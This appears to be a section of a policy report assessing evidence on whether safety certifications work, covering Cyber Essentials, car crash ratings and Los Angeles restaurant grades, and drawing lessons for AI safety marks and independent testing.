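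### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is perhaps the closest of these cases to an AI mark, because it concerns software, attackers and faults that may stay hidden for years. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can log in, defences against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire, a board member signs it and a certifier reviews the answers. The Plus version adds independent testing of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

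In *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), Anne W, an official at the government's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance than those without a certificate. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, gives an earlier figure of 80%, based on claims in 2022. That calculation compared organisations with the same policy, so at least differences in cover did not distort the result.

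Neither figure shows how often the same organisations claimed before they were certified. Suppose uncertified organisations make 10 claims a year per 1,000 policies and certified ones make 0.8, which is 92% fewer. If the organisations that sought certification were already careful and would have made only 2 claims per 1,000 without it, certification prevented 1.2 claims per 1,000, and the other 8 were due to existing differences between the two groups. Certification would still have cut their claims by 60%, but an average organisation couldn't expect a 92% reduction from getting certified.

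Certification is voluntary, and the few organisations that obtained it could easily have been more secure than the rest already. Fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record. Only businesses with a turnover below £20 million qualify for the free insurance, and among those with fewer than 10 staff, about 0.2% had a certificate. Many certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have adopted the protections without the scheme. The consultants warn that these organisations could be overconfident, but may also have been more inclined towards security to begin with.

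Some of the difference may also come from which insurance policy organisations claim on. The free policy covers losses only up to £25,000, and some certified organisations have a larger policy elsewhere. They might claim on the larger policy after a serious attack, in which case the free policy's claims records would make them look safer than they were.

Selection could also make the raw comparison understate the scheme's benefit. Certified organisations rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified. If certified organisations worried more because they held government data or large sums of clients' money, they were probably more attractive targets.

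The protections seem to work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Jose Such and colleagues in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities studied, while none were mitigated without them. A certificate helps only if it leads a company to adopt protections it would otherwise lack, or to discover that its existing ones aren't working. Marl International, a British lighting manufacturer, believed it already met about 90% of the basic requirements, but the outside assessment for the Plus certificate found faults that the company then fixed. That is one company's account, but it illustrates why an independent test might do more than a questionnaire.

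Pye Tait Consulting considered interviewing organisations before and after certification, but chose to compare certified and uncertified ones, partly because it was quicker. An insurer could get better evidence from records it may already hold. For organisations that bought a policy several years before certification, it could check whether claims fell more after certification than those of similar uncertified customers over the same period. AI insurers could collect this data from the start, before every careful customer has a certificate.

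### Crash tests that carmakers can't refuse

Car safety ratings show what can happen when sellers don't control whether their products are tested. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by car insurers, buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results even if the manufacturer objects. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, has published star ratings since 1997. In one of its first tests, it gave a single star to the Rover 100, which was legal to sell. Rover stopped making the car soon afterwards.

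People do fare better in higher-rated cars in real crashes. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall (2002) studied collisions between two cars in Sweden and found that people in cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30% less likely to die or be seriously injured than people in cars with two stars or no rating. Comparing two cars in the same collision helps account for the severity of the crash, although safer drivers may also choose safer cars. Charles Farmer (2005) of the IIHS found that in head-on crashes, the driver of a car rated "good" was 74% less likely to die than the driver of a car rated "poor".

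Those studies show that the tests measure real differences in safety, but not that publishing the ratings made carmakers improve their designs. Cars were also getting safer for other reasons, including new laws and better technology.

Car crash tests provide better evidence, because one IIHS test at first covered only one side of the car. In 2012 the IIHS began testing crashes to the front corner on the driver's side, and many manufacturers strengthened their designs in response. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had a "good" rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a "good" rating on the passenger's side too.

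The passenger's side serves as a rough comparison group. Both sides belonged to the same car, so general progress in car safety should have benefited them equally. The driver's side improved more, which suggests that the test caused much of its improvement. The difference also shows how narrowly a manufacturer may respond to a test. The IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and an AI tester would similarly need to keep trying attacks that developers hadn't prepared for.

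Crash ratings are strong evidence that independent testing and published results work, but not that letting sellers choose whether to take part does. A careless carmaker can't avoid a bad rating by declining to take part, and it can't try several laboratories and publish the best result. The IIHS also gives a Top Safety Pick award, which manufacturers can advertise. The award works like a safety mark, except that buyers can look up the ratings of the cars that didn't win.

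A tester with an ordinary customer account could test chatbots this way. Testing an agent that a bank has connected to its own customer records would be harder, because no outsider can buy that version. The results would also go out of date sooner than a crash rating, because developers update their products often.

### The restaurant grades that may not have worked

For years, the standard example of a label that made a product safer was the hygiene grade in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. A 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles County with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after the grades began in 1998. Inspection scores also rose, and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display their grade and others initially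 left it to the owner, but scores rose under both arrangements. This might support voluntary marks, but only the display was voluntary, and county inspectors visited every restaurant.

In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the fall in illness, using more hospital records and new data on infections that doctors must report, and found that the evidence did not show that the grades had caused it. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so hospital admissions there were unusually high and then returned to normal. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in other southern Californian counties, although none of them had changed its grading.

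Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year, and an outbreak raises the number to 125 just before the grades appear. When admissions return to 100, they have fallen by 20% even if the grades had no effect. Comparing the county with northern California wouldn't correct for this, because the outbreak hardly affected the north and the two regions were therefore not on the same trend.

The rise in inspection scores is still evidence that restaurants responded, but it can't replace the evidence on illness. Inspectors may score more generously when they know a restaurant must put a low grade in its window, and owners may fix the faults that lose them points without making the food much safer. Since this case did so much to convince economists that disclosure improves safety, they should probably be less confident of that than they were 10 years ago.

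People evaluating AI schemes could easily repeat the mistake of crediting certification for any later fall in incidents. Companies often become interested in certification after a serious incident, and incidents are likely to become less frequent afterwards whether or not the company gets a certificate. A fair evaluation would need several years of data from before the incident, which few AI products have.

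### Conditions that successful schemes share

The table compares these cases, and several from earlier sections, on six conditions that might help a mark improve safety. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Measurable harm | Independent checks | Sanctions | Standard above common practice | Informed party that rewards it | Follow-up data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | Yes | Of procedures | Loss of certificate | Unclear | Some buyers | Yes | Fewer injuries in the US; no clear effect in Denmark |
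| ISO 14001 | Yes | Of procedures | Weak | Unclear | Some carmakers | Yes | Mixed |
| US hospital accreditation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Medicare | Yes | Similar to state inspection |
| Cyber Essentials | Partly | Mainly at Plus level | Loss of some contracts | Probably | Government buyers | Partly | Far fewer claims; cause unclear |
| Car crash ratings | Yes | Yes | Published bad ratings | Yes | Insurers | Yes | Carmakers improved what was tested |
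| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Partly | Yes | Visible bad grades | Several grades | No | Yes | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
| Responsible Care, early years | Yes | No | No | No set level | Unclear | Yes | Members improved no faster |
| TRUSTe | Partly | Few | Rare | No | No | From outsiders | Members were less trustworthy |
| Energy Star before 2011 | Yes | Few | Few | Varied | Rebate schemes | Little | Approved fictitious products |
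| Gujarat audits after reform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal limits | The regulator | Yes | Pollution fell |
| **Evidence that the condition matters** | **Cases only** | **Experiments** | **Partly from an experiment** | **Cases only** | **Cases only** | **Cases only** | |

The evidence is strongest for independent checks. In a randomized trial in Gujarat, a reformed audit system made auditors more honest and reduced pollution. In California, safety inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random, so researchers could measure the effect of an inspection. Over the next four years, injury claims fell by 9.4% and compensation costs by 26% relative to similar workplaces that weren't inspected, according to ISHN, a magazine for safety professionals. Capital & Main reports that the savings came from both small and large claims, so the inspections probably didn't just prevent a few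 extreme accidents.

In both experiments, companies couldn't refuse the inspector, and the government could punish them for what the inspector found. A voluntary certifier who can only withhold a logo might have less effect. The emissions tests in New York also show that an outside inspector isn't enough if the inspector needs the customer's business.

The evidence on sanctions is weaker because nobody assigned penalties at random. The Gujarat plants that faced the harshest penalties cleaned up most, but they had also been the dirtiest, so they may have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

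The only evidence on the other four conditions is the comparison of cases, and ten cases can't separate six conditions that tend to occur together. TRUSTe had few checks, rare sanctions and no demanding standard, so its failure doesn't show which of these mattered most. The effect of rewards from informed buyers is especially hard to judge. King and colleagues found that suppliers to the car industry, where Ford, GM and Toyota favoured certified factories, were much more likely to get an ISO 14001 certificate. That shows buyers can persuade companies to get certified, but not that the companies then pollute less.

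Collecting follow-up data on accidents doesn't by itself prevent them, but it lets a scheme owner discover that a mark isn't working. Researchers could evaluate OHSAS 18001 because the US government already collected injury records from workplaces with and without a certificate. No public body collects comparable records for AI products.

The clearest improvements in the table, in crash protection and in Gujarat's pollution, came from assessments that companies could not refuse. The best evidence that a voluntary scheme improved safety comes from the American study of OHSAS 18001, though the Danish study casts some doubt on how widely that result applies.

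There still seems to be no before-and-after study of AI safety marks. A certifier with more applicants than it can handle could start one cheaply by assessing them in random order. Companies still waiting after six months would then be a fair comparison group for those already certified, provided that an independent tester recorded how each company's products behaved on the day it applied and later measured both groups in the same way.
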